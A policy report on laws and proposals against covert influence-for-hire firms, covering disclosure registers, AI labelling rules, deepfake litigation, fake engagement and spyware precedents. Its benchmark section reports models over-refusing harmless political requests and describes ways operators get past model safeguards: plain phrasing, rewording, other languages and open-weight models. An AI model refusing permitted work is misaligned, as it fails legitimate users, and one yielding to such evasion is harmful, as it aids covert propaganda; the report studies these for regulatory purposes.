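Britain's registration rules leave corporate clients the most freedom. In one example in the Home Office's guidance, a foreign business hires a lobbying firm to press ministers for looser regulation, and neither has to register. The EU's definition covers a company that tries to influence legislation, but it is limited to decisions that apply generally. It would probably not cover a campaign like the one that Team Jorge's accounts ran against a British health agency after the agency investigated a single laboratory, even if the campaign took place in an EU country.

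Firms can also describe their work as something the laws do not cover. The EU exempts "purely ancillary services", and lists marketing, computer services and graphic design among its examples. The exemption does not apply to anyone with direct influence over the message or control over its distribution, so running personas should not qualify, but supplying the software or audience analysis might. FARA exempts academic and scientific work only if it is genuine, which is hard to judge when a company like IntelEye calls its fake accounts research. Monitoring public opinion for a client usually involves no public message, so the labelling rules do not apply, even if the client later uses the results to plan a covert campaign.

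These laws protect a country's own voters, so the government best placed to stop a firm may have no disclosure law that applies to it. If the firm in country A were based in Paris and aimed its personas at Togo, the EU's advertising rules would not cover the work. The British register covers only activities in the UK, and FARA mainly concerns influence on Americans. Archimedes did much of its political work in Africa from an office in Tel Aviv, and under these rules a European or American competitor could do the same without naming its clients.

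Finally, most of the duties depend on the firm to report itself. Parallel Parliament's *Foreign Influence Registration Scheme* (2026) reproduces a minister's answer that Britain's public register held 11 registrations on 5 March 2026, eight months after the scheme began. The register omits some entries for security reasons, and labelled messages need no registration, so the number of declared arrangements is higher. A low total could mean that few such arrangements exist or that few people declare them. In the Australian Parliament's *Committee comment*, legislators expressed concern that a similar scheme in Australia had very few registrations and minimal enforcement six years after it was set up.

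### Charities, journalists and the foreign-agent label

The main objection to foreign-agent laws is that governments have used them against critics. Russia's law of 2012 required non-profits that received foreign money and took part in loosely defined "political activity" to register as foreign agents. Later amendments added news organisations and individuals, and under a 2022 law foreign "influence" was enough, even without foreign money. Officials named Meduza a foreign agent in April 2021, and many of its advertisers left. Weeks after the designation, its reporters traced Fazze to a Moscow office. That December, Russia's Supreme Court ordered the closure of the human rights group Memorial, mainly because it had not put the required label on its material. In June 2022 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the 2012 law violated freedom of association.

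Hungary required charities with foreign donors to register under a 2017 law, which the EU's Court of Justice found unlawful in 2020. Georgia adopted a law in 2024 for organisations that get more than a fifth of their money from abroad, and in 2025 another that its ruling party presented as a translation of FARA. American prosecutors had used FARA itself for a similar purpose in 1951, when they prosecuted W. E. B. Du Bois, the Black scholar and civil rights leader, over a petition campaign against nuclear weapons. The judge acquitted him because the government had not shown that he was anyone's agent.

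These laws differ in what they treat as evidence of foreign control. Russia and Georgia treated foreign funding as a reason to suspect a charity, whether or not the donor told it what to do. The British scheme applies only when there is an instruction. In its examples, a wildlife charity must register if a foreign ministry pays it to lobby political parties, but not if it lobbies the same parties while receiving regular donations from the ministry with no conditions. Recognised news publishers are exempt, and officials can keep an entry off the public register if publishing it would put someone in serious danger.

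Australia relies more on exemptions, which cover registered charities, religious and artistic activity, and members of certain professions (Australian Government, 2024). A parliamentary committee recalled that the original bill resembled FARA and would have applied very widely, and that legislators narrowed it because of concerns about free political expression. The EU avoids the foreign-agent label by asking every sponsor the same questions, although its ban on foreign sponsors before elections depends on nationality.

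These exemptions probably do little to hinder the exposure of covert firms, because a firm running invented voters would not register under a broader law either. A broad duty to declare foreign links tends to burden charities and newspapers most, because they have offices, accounts and staff that officials can find. Such a duty can also produce useful information about firms with a reputation to protect. SKDK ended its work for Israel after reporters read its FARA filing. A narrower law based on instructions would also have required that filing, because a foreign government had hired the firm under a contract.

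Careful drafting cannot protect charities from a government that controls the prosecutors and courts. Georgia's use of American wording shows this, because FARA's phrase about acting at a foreign principal's "request" is broad enough to cover a charity that agrees to a donor's suggestion. The EU requires most of the authorities that enforce its advertising rules to be independent of political pressure, which offers some protection if national governments respect that requirement.

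## Rules on synthetic media, fake engagement and their suppliers

Laws meant to identify the client work only if someone in the chain declares who it is. Governments also regulate the tools and services a firm uses, whoever is paying, including synthetic media, bought likes, phone numbers and the platforms that carry the posts. AI companies have their own rules too. These rules can hamper a firm even if its client is never identified, provided the firm can't easily replace what they restrict.

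### Article 50 of the EU's AI Act

Article 50 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, sets out when people must be told that they are dealing with AI. It gives different duties to "providers", which develop an AI system and put it into use under their own name, and "deployers", which use a system professionally. OpenAI is the provider of ChatGPT, and an agency that writes posts with ChatGPT is a deployer.

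Providers must design chatbots and similar systems to tell people they are talking to AI. They must also put a machine-readable mark on generated text, images, audio and video, and offer a way to detect it. Deployers must visibly label deepfakes, as well as AI-generated text published to inform people about matters of public interest.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) interpret these duties broadly. A deepfake can show a realistic invented person as well as a real one. AI bots on social networks count as interactive systems, and an AI agent that deals with strangers should disclose both that it is AI and whom it is acting for. Read literally, this would require every AI persona that argues with a French voter to disclose that it is AI and name whoever it works for. The guidelines do not bind the EU's Court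 of Justice, which ultimately decides what the article means.

A firm outside the EU has the same duties if it foresees that people there will see its output, and the European Commission counts posting a deepfake on the open internet as foreseeing it. The exceptions leave a careful firm some room:

- AI-written text needs no label if a person has checked its substance, including the facts, and somebody takes editorial responsibility. The publisher should make that person's or company's identity and contact details public, so a site with invented bylines, like "Malaysia Pulse", could not honestly use this exception.
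- The chatbot rule does not apply to replies that an employee properly reviews and sends, although longer published text may still need a label.
- Providers need not mark AI translations or corrected spelling, but they must mark paraphrases and summaries. A propagandist can therefore write an article in Russian and have AI translate it without any required mark.
- Private individuals may post unlabelled deepfakes, but a person who regularly earns money from the activity counts as a professional.

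The act also exempts AI systems built and used solely for scientific research. A company in the EU that described its fake accounts as research, as IntelEye did in Israel, would have to show that they had no other purpose.

Clients usually have no disclosure duty under Article 50. According to the Commission, a company that commissions an advertisement and leaves the agency to decide whether and how to use AI is not a deployer. The marks show how a file was made but not who made it, whereas the EU's political advertising notices name the sponsor.

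Most of these duties began on 2 August 2026. In July, the European Union adopted amendments that gave providers whose generators were already on the market until 2 December to start marking their output. The chatbot and labelling duties were not delayed. In June, the Commission released a voluntary code of practical steps (European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026)), and regulators will mostly check whether signatories follow it. The full set of duties has applied for only a few days, so nobody can measure its effect yet.

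The maximum fine is the higher of €15 million and 3% of worldwide turnover, or the lower of the two for small companies. An influence-for-hire firm with a turnover of €1 million could be fined at most €30,000. Team Jorge asked for €6 million, 200 times as much, for one election.

Marking by AI companies is more promising than labelling by the firms, because it does not rely on the firms' honesty. Open-weight models weaken this safeguard. The act covers free and open-source AI systems, but someone who publishes only a model, without building a usable system around it, has no duty under Article 50. A firm that builds its own generator from that model becomes the provider and must mark the output itself, so the marking again depends on the firm's honesty.

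### Labels in China and India

China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, require AI services offered to the public there to add a visible label and hidden metadata to synthetic text, images, audio and video. Platforms must check for the metadata and warn users about suspected AI content, and people who post such material must declare it. A service may provide a file without the visible label if the user asks for it and accepts responsibility for labelling it, but the service must then keep records for at least six months. The rules protect audiences in China, so they do little about a Chinese contractor that posts on Facebook or X.

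India amended its internet rules in February 2026 to require AI tools to label realistic synthetic audio and video and embed lasting metadata. The largest platforms must ask users whether an upload is synthetic and check their answers. Platforms have three hours to obey a lawful removal order, down from 36. The definition of synthetic content does not cover text alone, so a firm that uses AI only to write comments does not have to label them.

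Both countries place more duties on platforms than Article 50 does. These duties help against anonymous operators, because the authorities can find a platform more easily than a firm. They also give governments that censor their critics, particularly China's, another way to control what people post.

### Invented people in New York advertisements

Since 9 June 2026, a more specific New York rule has required advertisers to disclose any "synthetic performer", meaning an AI-generated person whom viewers would not recognise as any particular real person. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) applies to businesses selling property or services, but only if they actually know that the performer is synthetic. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one.

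This law covers the AI influencers that Doublespeed rents out to sell products. It does not cover a synthetic voter who supports a candidate, because the advertiser must have a commercial purpose and be selling something. Audio advertisements are exempt, as are media companies that carry an advertisement. A clone of a recognisable politician does not count as a synthetic performer, though other laws may protect the politician.

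The law firm Croke Fairchild notes in *New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* that the statute does not specify who enforces it or what counts as a single violation, so a thousand versions of one video might cost an advertiser $1,000 or almost $5 million. The firm expects the state's attorney general to enforce the law.

### Deepfakes of candidates

More than half of American states have laws about election deepfakes. Many ban deceptive AI depictions of candidates shortly before a vote or require a label on them. American courts treat such laws with suspicion because they restrict political speech based on its content. Courts apply "strict scrutiny", under which the state must show that it has a compelling reason for the law and that no less restrictive measure would achieve the same end.

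California's AB 2839 let people who received "materially deceptive" election content sue for damages, and exempted satire only if it carried a label. Makers of political parodies challenged the law in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), and Judge John Mendez struck it down. He accepted that protecting elections was a compelling aim but found that the law both censored speech and forced people to speak, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They ‘Kill the Joke’* (2025).

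Earlier that month, Mendez had also struck down AB 2655, which would have made platforms remove deepfakes of candidates that users reported close to an election. Bloomberg Law's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) reported that X Corp., Elon Musk's social media company, was among the challengers. The law conflicted with Section 230, a federal statute that shields platforms from most liability for what users post. California appealed, and the challengers filed their answering brief in March 2026, according to *Kohls v. Bonta*, a page by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which is involved in the litigation.

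In Montana, a political committee called Accountability in State Government used synthetic media to alter candidates' photographs on flyers, adding pride flags and preferred pronouns. Three candidates filed complaints. On 16 September 2026 a federal judge blocked the state from enforcing its deepfake law against the committee and its treasurer, a former legislator. AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen* explains that the law again failed strict scrutiny because it was not narrow enough. The order protects only those two plaintiffs, and *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law* (Lutey, 2026) reports that it lets them use AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 election.

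In February 2026 a federal appeals court left Minnesota's law on political deepfakes in force for now. It agreed that a politician could sue over the law but refused to block it because she had waited 16 months before asking (Law360's *8th Circuit Affirms Standing, Denial Of Relief In Political Deepfake Case* (2026)). The ruling does not mean that the law would pass strict scrutiny.

All these challengers were open about their work, and some were joking. A covert firm would be unlikely to bring such a case, since it would have to identify itself. Laws about false depictions of candidates also fail to cover much of what these firms do. The AI-generated Trump supporters on TikTok, for instance, were presented as ordinary Americans. A law banning a specific deception, such as the false caller ID in the Biden robocalls, would probably be easier to defend in court, because judges would not have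 to decide which political messages are misleading.

### Likes and followers

In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, adopted a rule that bans fake reviews. The ban covers AI-generated testimonials from customers who do not exist, according to *AI, Influencers, and Liability*, a guide for marketing agencies by the law firm Coblentz Patch Duffy & Bass. The rule also bans buying and selling "fake indicators of social media influence", including followers, likes and views that come from bots or hijacked accounts. The FTC can seek penalties of more than $50,000 for each knowing violation.

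The rule applies different tests to sellers and buyers. A seller breaks it by supplying indicators that it knew, or should have known, were fake, if people can use them to exaggerate their own importance "for a commercial purpose". A buyer breaks it only if the purchase actually misrepresents the buyer's importance for such a purpose. The rule clearly covers an influencer who buys followers to charge sponsors more, but probably not a candidate who buys them to look popular, because winning votes is not normally a commercial aim.

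The seller's position is less certain. A shop could use the same fake followers as a politician, so an engagement seller could arguably break the rule even if all its customers were politicians. The seller could reply that likes on a campaign post have no commercial use. No court is known to have ruled on the question. An influence-for-hire firm's position is even less clear, because it buys the likes to earn its fee but uses them to exaggerate its client's importance, not its own.

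The FTC had pursued such sellers before. In 2019 it settled a case against Devumi, an American company that sold fake followers, and its owner, with a $2.5 million judgment. A seller in Russia would be much harder for the FTC to reach, and at least one of the businesses the NATO centre bought from in its tests probably operates there.

### Phone numbers

Britain and Russia have targeted the phone numbers that fake accounts need. The British ban makes it an offence to possess or supply a SIM farm, a device that holds many SIM cards at once, without a legitimate reason. The University of Cambridge dates the ban to April 2025, when the government announced it, but the ban had not yet taken effect in December 2025. The university's researchers published a year of prices ending in July 2025, so their study cannot show whether the ban made British numbers scarcer.

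Russia's ban on registering accounts for other people drove Russian phone numbers off the sellers' lists, but sellers operating from Russia kept offering numbers from other countries. A national ban mostly removes one country's numbers from sale. That could matter on Telegram or WhatsApp, where a foreign number looks suspicious, but an operator on Facebook can use numbers from another country.

One SIM card can verify accounts on hundreds of platforms, according to Anton Dek of the Cambridge study, so sellers can spread its cost over many sales. Verification codes still cost more in countries where SIM cards are expensive, and Dek thinks this probably reduces malicious activity. A ban on SIM farms could have a similar effect if it raised sellers' costs and was in force where the devices are.

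### What the Digital Services Act asks of platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess each year the serious risks their services create, including risks to elections, and to take reasonable steps against them. Platforms must consider deliberate manipulation of the service through inauthentic use or automation, but the act does not ban fake accounts. Possible steps include prominently marking deceptive images, audio and video, whether or not they were made with AI. Platforms can be fined up to 6% of their worldwide turnover, but the firms that run the fake accounts face no fines under these provisions.

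Enforcement has been slow. The Commission opened a case against Meta in April 2024 over suspected failures to deal with deceptive advertisements, disinformation campaigns and coordinated inauthentic behaviour. Its preliminary finding of 3 December 2026 concerned fraud, Smalley (2026) reported for The Record in *European Commission: Meta likely broke the law by allowing scam ads*. The Commission believes that Meta did too little about advertisements that had appeared billions of times in the EU, some with AI-generated public figures promoting bogus investments. Meta had identified the risk in its first four annual assessments, but the risk remained largely unchanged. Meta can still respond before the Commission decides whether to fine it.

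In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly because anyone could buy a blue check mark that users might take as proof of identity. Paid check marks can make a fake account look trustworthy, so the decision is relevant to influence operations, although it concerned a product that X sold openly.

The act's general wording lets it cover tactics that legislators had not foreseen. But the Commission must show that a platform's precautions were inadequate, and a platform can always point to some precautions. Test purchases could help the Commission prove inadequacy. In the NATO centre's latest round, X removed far more of the fake accounts than TikTok did, which is evidence that a platform could achieve more if it tried harder. Regulators would need to repeat the tests with political posts.

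### What avatar and voice companies check

Large AI companies and sellers of synthetic presenters and voices forbid covert influence campaigns in their terms of use. A cheap subscription was enough to evade such terms in 2023. Graphika found that a pro-Chinese network had posted clips from an invented news channel, "Wolf News", presented by avatars from Synthesia, a London company whose subscriptions started at about $30 a month. Synthesia's avatars also appeared that winter in videos supporting Burkina Faso's military rulers. The company banned the users responsible and later limited news-style videos to corporate customers.

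Synthesia requires anyone who wants a custom avatar to record the consent of the person it copies. This protects people from unauthorised clones, but Wolf News used ready-made presenters, whose actors had already agreed to appear in customers' videos. ElevenLabs, whose generator Paul Carpenter used for the Biden robocalls, later blocked users from cloning the voices of leading American and British candidates. This block would not have affected the Social Design Agency's videos, whose narrators were anonymous. Recorded Future ran their voiceovers through ElevenLabs' own detection tool, which identified several as made with its software, so a supplier can help investigators even when its checks have failed to stop a customer.

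Customer checks have the same gap as Article 50. A video company can verify that a marketing agency exists and has paid its bill, but the agency's clients never open an account. Unless the company reviews the videos, an agency with honest clients and one covert client will look respectable.

### How often models refuse

*InfoOps Bench*, the July 2026 test of 17 models on state-backed propaganda, also measures how often the models refuse. Quelle and colleagues phrased each request in four ways, none of which mentioned propaganda. A plain request for a social media post succeeded most often, so an operator gained little from an elaborate cover story.

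The developer made far more difference than the size of the model. Anthropic's three models restated the claim or made it worse in 9% to 13% of responses, OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models in 45% to 54%, and Mistral's three small Ministral models in 88% to 91%. The Ministral models often added made-up details. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol always produced a post but never exaggerated the claim, and it toned the claim down in 35% of responses. Claude Opus 5's rate was 13%, against about 3% for its predecessor, so newer models are not always stricter.

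Another model judged the responses and agreed with human judges 92% of the time on the main measure. All the requests were in English. Safeguards tend to be weaker in other languages, so a firm working in Bengali or Hausa might get fewer refusals.

In the first of two control tests, Quelle and colleagues asked the models for posts about 50 uncontroversial facts, such as France hosting the 2024 Olympics. Anthropic's models complied with only 70% to 72% of these requests, so part of their low score reflects general caution about politics. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models complied with 95% to 97%, and the Ministral models complied with requests for harmless facts and for propaganda at nearly the same rate.

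The second test used 50 well-founded criticisms of China. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 18% of these, compared with 96% of the harmless facts. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, blocked 55 of 200 such requests on its own servers. These refusals are political censorship, and a firm working for a Chinese client would probably not encounter them.

The first control test matters most for influence-for-hire work, because much of what these firms publish would pass as ordinary political writing. The Kenyan operator who praised a minister, for example, did not need the model to state anything false. A model that refused every such request would also refuse honest campaign staff, so the developer has to distinguish them from hired operators by the account's behaviour, such as requests for dozens of personas.

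Partial refusal still has some value. An operator who sent 1,000 requests like those in the benchmark to Claude Haiku 4.5 would get about 90 usable posts and more than 900 failures that Anthropic could notice. The operator could then lose the account, or could reword the requests until they worked, as the operator behind the Malaysian platform did.

### Why open-weight models limit these controls

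An operator can download an open-weight model if a closed one refuses its requests. The best open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed ones, so a developer that tightens its rules delays operators by a few months at most. Many influence tasks, such as writing passable comments in several languages, involve no delay because open-weight models can already do them. DC Weekly more than doubled its output using GPT-3, and Hackenburg and colleagues trained a small open-weight model to be as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o.

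*InfoOps Bench* suggests that many firms would not even have to remove safeguards. The Ministral models and Google's Gemma 4, which complied in 78% of cases, are open-weight, and the smallest can run on an ordinary computer. Filters like Moonshot's run on the company's servers, so they do not affect copies run elsewhere. Licences do not help much either, because nobody monitors what users do. Meta's licence for Llama forbids disinformation, yet Recorded Future concluded that the Russian operation CopyCop was probably running uncensored versions of Llama.

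Controls on closed models can still catch firms that use them for convenience. Running a model privately requires equipment and technical staff, and operators have kept returning to commercial services despite bans.

### What each rule leaves lawful

The last column of the table considers each rule alone. Another law, such as Britain's foreign interference offence, may still forbid the same conduct.

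| Layer | Rule | Who is bound | What an influence-for-hire firm can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content in the EU | AI Act, Article 50 | AI providers and professional users, but not a client that leaves AI decisions to its agency | Post human-written text under invented names |
| Advertising in New York | Synthetic performer law | Businesses that advertise goods or services | Use invented people in political videos, or in any audio advertisement |
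| Elections in US states | Deepfake laws, where courts have not blocked them | Mostly people who publish deceptive depictions of candidates | Invent voters who support or attack a candidate |
| Content in China and India | Labelling rules | AI services, platforms and, in China, people who post | Aim unlabelled material at other countries; in India, post AI-written text |
| Fake engagement in the US | FTC rule | Sellers, and buyers with a commercial purpose | Probably buy likes for a politician |
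| Phone numbers | British ban on SIM farms; Russian ban on registering accounts for others | People who possess or supply the devices; people who register the accounts | Buy codes from sellers and numbers in other countries |
| Platforms in the EU | Digital Services Act | Very large platforms | Run fake accounts until the platform removes them |
| AI suppliers | Terms of use and customer checks | The supplier's customers, by contract | Run an open-weight model whose licence allows the work |

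## Proposals for constraining the trade

Many existing rules fail because they rely on covert firms to declare themselves, or because firms can easily replace whatever the rules restrict. Proposals for better rules target the client, the firm, its suppliers or the records that platforms keep. Each can be judged by which part of the trade it would affect, what evidence suggests it would work, how firms would respond and what lawful activity it would burden. Lawmakers must also decide exactly what to forbid.

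### Conduct or content

Some reformers would regulate conduct, meaning invented identities and hidden payments, regardless of what is posted. Meta's policy on coordinated inauthentic behaviour takes this approach, as does the caller-ID law that American regulators applied to the robocalls that cloned Biden's voice. Others would regulate content, such as deepfakes of candidates or false claims about vaccines, no matter who publishes it.

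The main argument for content rules is that a falsehood can do harm even when its sponsor is named. If Fazze's influencers had named their client, their viewers would still have heard misleading figures about vaccine deaths. But content rules miss much of what these firms sell. The Kenyan operator's praise for a minister may have been accurate, and the invented Trump supporters on TikTok mostly offered opinions.

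Free-speech advocates object that content rules require officials to decide what is false. As The Jerusalem Post observed when reporters exposed Team Jorge, many societies cannot agree about basic facts. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the US Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals and refused to treat all false statements as unprotected speech. Governments can also abuse the power to decide what is false, as in Russia, where courts have jailed critics of the war in Ukraine under a March 2022 law against "false information" about the army.

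Rules on conduct, such as bans on fake accounts, threaten anonymity because they would also cover a dissident who posts under an invented name and photograph. Ohio fined Margaret McIntyre for handing out unsigned leaflets against a school tax, and in 1995 the Supreme Court ruled that the state could not ban anonymous campaign literature. Rules on disclosing payment have done better in court. In *Citizens United* (2010), the Supreme Court let companies spend freely on elections but upheld, by eight votes to one, the duty to say who paid for an advertisement.

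A law could target influence firms rather than dissidents by forbidding anyone to pay, or be paid, for running accounts that pose as several different people. It would not affect a lone critic who uses a pseudonym, and prosecutors could prove a violation from logins and invoices without showing that any post was false. An exile group whose staff post under false names for their own safety would need an exception, perhaps for workers who each use one pseudonym. The law would not cover openly sponsored lies.

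### Making the client answer

A client could commit the same offence by commissioning such accounts through an agency. One model is Britain's Bribery Act 2010, which makes a company liable if someone acting for it pays a bribe to win it business, unless the company had adequate procedures to prevent this. Prosecutors need not show that its managers knew. Under a similar rule, a mining company could not defend itself by showing that its PR agency had invoiced the work as "digital consulting".

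Nobody has tried this on influence operations, so the only evidence comes from comparable cases. After the Biden robocalls, penalties worked on Lingo, a telephone company that needed its regulator's goodwill, but not on the consultant behind the calls. Listed companies and political parties in countries with working courts resemble Lingo, but the Russian presidency does not.

Firms would respond by adding intermediaries and writing less down. Competition authorities face the same problem with price-fixing cartels, and often spare the first member to confess from punishment. A similar offer would give a firm or its employees a reason to reveal the client's identity, which investigators most often lack. Honest companies would bear the burden of checking what their agencies do. The law would also need an exception for research, because the NATO centre's test purchases and Recorded Future's smear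 of an invented company both involved paying for fake accounts. Firms could abuse it by calling their fake accounts research, as IntelEye did.

A ban on governments buying influence services has an American precedent. Since 1951, Congress's spending laws have barred federal agencies from spending money on unauthorised "publicity or propaganda". In 2005 congressional auditors found that the Education Department had broken this rule by paying the commentator Armstrong Williams, through a PR firm, to promote its schools policy without disclosing the payment. The auditors could show this because they could obtain the contracts, but they had no power to punish the department.

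Publishing government contracts can reveal much about the trade, even in an authoritarian state. Ohlberg, for example, mapped China's industry partly from procurement records. But security services, the most likely buyers of covert work abroad, keep such purchases secret. Democracies also buy this kind of work. Reuters reported in 2024 that the US military had used fake accounts to discredit China's Covid vaccine in the Philippines. A government that wants to keep this option will probably exempt its armed forces and intelligence agencies from any ban.

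Parties are easier to audit, at least where campaigns must report payments to subcontractors, as they do in California. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, notes that covert influence tactics have been part of campaigns in many countries for years, and cites Andrés Sepúlveda's rigging of Latin American elections in the 2000s. A party could ask a wealthy supporter to pay the firm instead, so a ban on parties hiring these firms would have to cover spending coordinated with the campaign. Either ban would do little harm to honest buyers, since a health ministry, for example, could still pay influencers openly.

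### Licensing influence contractors

Licensing the firms themselves would give a regulator something to revoke, but covert firms often look like respectable ones. Thomas and Reyes describe Predictvia, a company registered in Florida that Meta linked in 2023 to dozens of fake accounts and several fake websites aimed at politics in Guatemala and Honduras. On its website, the company described itself as "in the front line of the fight against misinformation". It would probably have received a licence and used it in its advertising.

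BlackCore, which has no legal status as a company, would not have applied for a licence. Britain's foreign-influence register had 11 public entries after eight months, which suggests that many other firms would not apply either. Licensing would mostly burden pollsters, small marketing agencies and campaign consultants, and a government could refuse licences to its opponents' advisers. A criminal offence of operating fake personas for pay would cover the same misconduct without requiring everyone else to get a licence to work in politics.

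### What happened to the spyware companies

Licensing has worked better for commercial spyware, which companies sell to governments for breaking into phones. Governments have used a wider range of measures against the spyware trade than against influence firms.

The United States put the Israeli company NSO Group on a trade blacklist in November 2021, prohibiting US exports to it, according to *United States Makes Efforts to Curb Misuse of Surveillance Technology* (2022). Israel's defence ministry then sharply cut the permits it gave such companies. Globes' *Defense Ministry sets sights on ADINT companies* reports layoffs and lower sales at NSO and the closure of three other firms. The blacklist still mattered in May 2025, when White House aides cancelled a meeting after learning that NSO hoped to get off it, Stars and Stripes (2025) reported.

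The US government also limited its own purchases of commercial spyware. A 2023 executive order barred federal agencies from using spyware that others had used to penetrate the devices of US personnel. Fortune (2024) reported that agency heads had to certify that any commercial spyware program posed no significant security risk. In February 2024 the government added visa restrictions for people involved in misusing spyware, but an official would not say whether the restrictions would immediately affect anyone in particular.

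Sanctions can be reversed. The U.S. Treasury sanctioned people linked to Intellexa, a consortium that sells the Predator spyware. According to The Record, it later lifted the sanctions on a top executive, a specialist in offshore companies and the owner of a business that processed Intellexa's payments. Members of the U.S. Senate (2026) expressed "deep concern" in a letter that February.

Some buyers went elsewhere. Some Israeli officials told The Jerusalem Post that American, Chinese and other suppliers had replaced the blacklisted companies. The officials have an interest in saying so, but *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) cites British intelligence that about 100 countries have bought intrusion tools, which is enough demand to support new sellers.

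Britain and France have led the main international effort on spyware, the Pall Mall Process, since 2024. The UK government's *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025) is voluntary, and 27 countries have signed it. A study for *International Cybersecurity Thermometer inches higher in 2026* (2026), a report by the industry group Cybersecurity Tech Accord, found little evidence that signatories had changed their behaviour. Spyware companies still had a presence or infrastructure in seven of them.

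On 11 November 2026, 14 of the 43 countries represented at a conference endorsed guidelines for commercial hacking firms. The guidelines ask sellers to vet customers and stop sales when serious misuse is a credible risk, but include no penalties (Martin, 2026, *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms*). Natalia Krapiva of the digital rights group Access Now said campaigners had wanted mandatory "kill switches" for disabling the tools (Starks, 2026, *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process*). Israel, home to many of the vendors, is not taking part.

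### Where the comparison holds and fails

The influence and spyware trades share clients and even staff. Former NSO employees founded IntelEye, and Freedom House reports that at least 19 of the 48 governments it has identified as pursuing critics abroad have used spyware. In both trades the damage usually happens outside the seller's country, so its government has little reason to act until an ally complains. Full-service influence firms, like spyware vendors, are few enough to identify by name. Bradshaw and colleagues counted more than 65, although thousands of small websites sell engagement.

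Influence firms differ from spyware vendors mainly in what they need. A spyware vendor depends on undiscovered flaws in phones, which are scarce and expensive, and on engineers who can exploit them. An influence firm can buy verification codes for cents and download a model. Blacklisting IntelEye would not remove DeepSeek from its computers, though it might deter banks, investors and any legitimate marketing clients. Breaking into a phone is also a crime almost everywhere, whereas posting an opinion under a false name is usually lawful.

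Some of the services that influence firms sell fall within the spyware measures. The Pall Mall Process covers hackers for hire, which fairly describes Hanan when he entered African officials' Telegram accounts. Governments could also copy the limits on spyware purchases by refusing to hire any agency that uses fake accounts for other clients. This would affect large communications groups with public contracts, but not the Social Design Agency.

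### Whether export law covers influence services

Israel's law is the most important test because so many of the exposed firms are Israeli. The Ministry of Defense's *Defense Export Control Law, 5766-2007* (2007), in an unofficial translation, requires a licence to export defence equipment, know-how or services. A "defense service" must relate to such equipment or know-how. DECA, the agency that enforces the law, says it relies on lists of controlled products drawn up by international bodies such as the Wassenaar Arrangement. The law does not mention running fake accounts for a foreign politician.

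The law might cover training, because its definition of know-how includes the organisation and "methods of action" of armed forces, police and intelligence services. Teaching a foreign intelligence service to run covert campaigns could arguably fit that definition. BlackCore trained government employees in Angola to launch an influence operation, so whether the law applied would depend partly on which agency employed them. No public case has tested this reading.

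Shibolet's *Q1 2026 International Trade Regulation Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that a draft Israeli law of March 2026 would extend controls to unlisted civilian goods and technology, but only where there are concerns about weapons of mass destruction, sanctions evasion or terrorism. The EU's export rules contain a similar clause for tools that secretly monitor people. It might cover an influence firm's profiling software but not its fake accounts. None of these regimes mentions influence services.

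An opinion article in Orient XXI rejects the claim that Israel leaves the trade unregulated. It argues that a defence ministry security unit watches former intelligence officers and so must have chosen to let Hanan operate. Such supervision may exist, but the article infers permission from the fact that nobody stopped him.

In theory, adding influence services to the Israeli law would have a considerable effect. Citizens need a marketing licence even to negotiate a defence export, so Hanan would have needed one before his first online meeting with the undercover reporters. Working without a licence carries up to three years in prison. The Jerusalem Post, however, doubted that Israel could easily distinguish campaigns it dislikes from similar ones against Iran's government. It also reported that Israel had used spyware exports to win allies, so the government might license influence work for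 the same reason. According to The New York Times, an Israeli ministry hired STOIC, though the minister denied it.

### Customer checks by suppliers

AI companies, web hosts and payment services could be required to verify their customers' identities and check for signs of covert work. Some of this work certainly passes through ordinary commercial suppliers. The automatic posting system that Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues built used ChatGPT for text, Freepik for images and a commercial tool for publishing. Any of these suppliers could have questioned an account that was running fake personas on seven platforms.

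Checks on payments look most promising against engagement sellers. The four seller addresses that the NATO researchers could identify were all at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, so one company could probably have told investigators who held them. The researchers recommend sanctions on the sellers and closer cooperation with financial intelligence units.

Authorities already punish suppliers that fail to check whom a payment is for. Shibolet's update reports that IMG Academy, a Florida sports school, agreed in 2026 to pay $1.72 million for accepting tuition fees on behalf of two sanctioned parents. Other people made the payments, but the Treasury noted that minimal checks would have identified the parents. A similar duty could require an AI company or a bank to ask an agency who its client is, at least where there is a real possibility that the client is sanctioned.

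Influence firms could get round such checks by having a respectable agency open the account, running an open-weight model, or using what Gouliev calls bulletproof hosting, meaning hosts that ignore complaints. Doppelgänger used such hosts. A bill that the US House passed in January 2026 could lead cloud companies to check customers more carefully, but it aims to stop foreign users from renting advanced AI chips, which are not needed to write comments.

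Identity checks would burden people with good reasons not to identify themselves to an American company, such as activists in repressive countries. Limiting the checks to customers who generate dozens of personas or automate many accounts would spare most users, but it would also give operators a reason to split the work among suppliers, as some already do.

### The price of a phone number

Researchers at the University of Cambridge argue that regulating SIM cards could discourage online manipulation. Their price data can be used to test this idea. An operation that keeps 1,000 accounts running for six months, replacing those that platforms remove, would need to buy about 3,900 verification codes if 90% of them work, or 16,700 if only 21% do.

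| Average price per code | Cost if 90% work | Cost if 21% work |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 (United Kingdom) | $390 | $1,670 |
| $0.26 (United States) | $1,010 | $4,330 |
| $3.24 (Australia) | $12,600 | $54,000 |
| $4.93 (Japan) | $19,170 | $82,170 |

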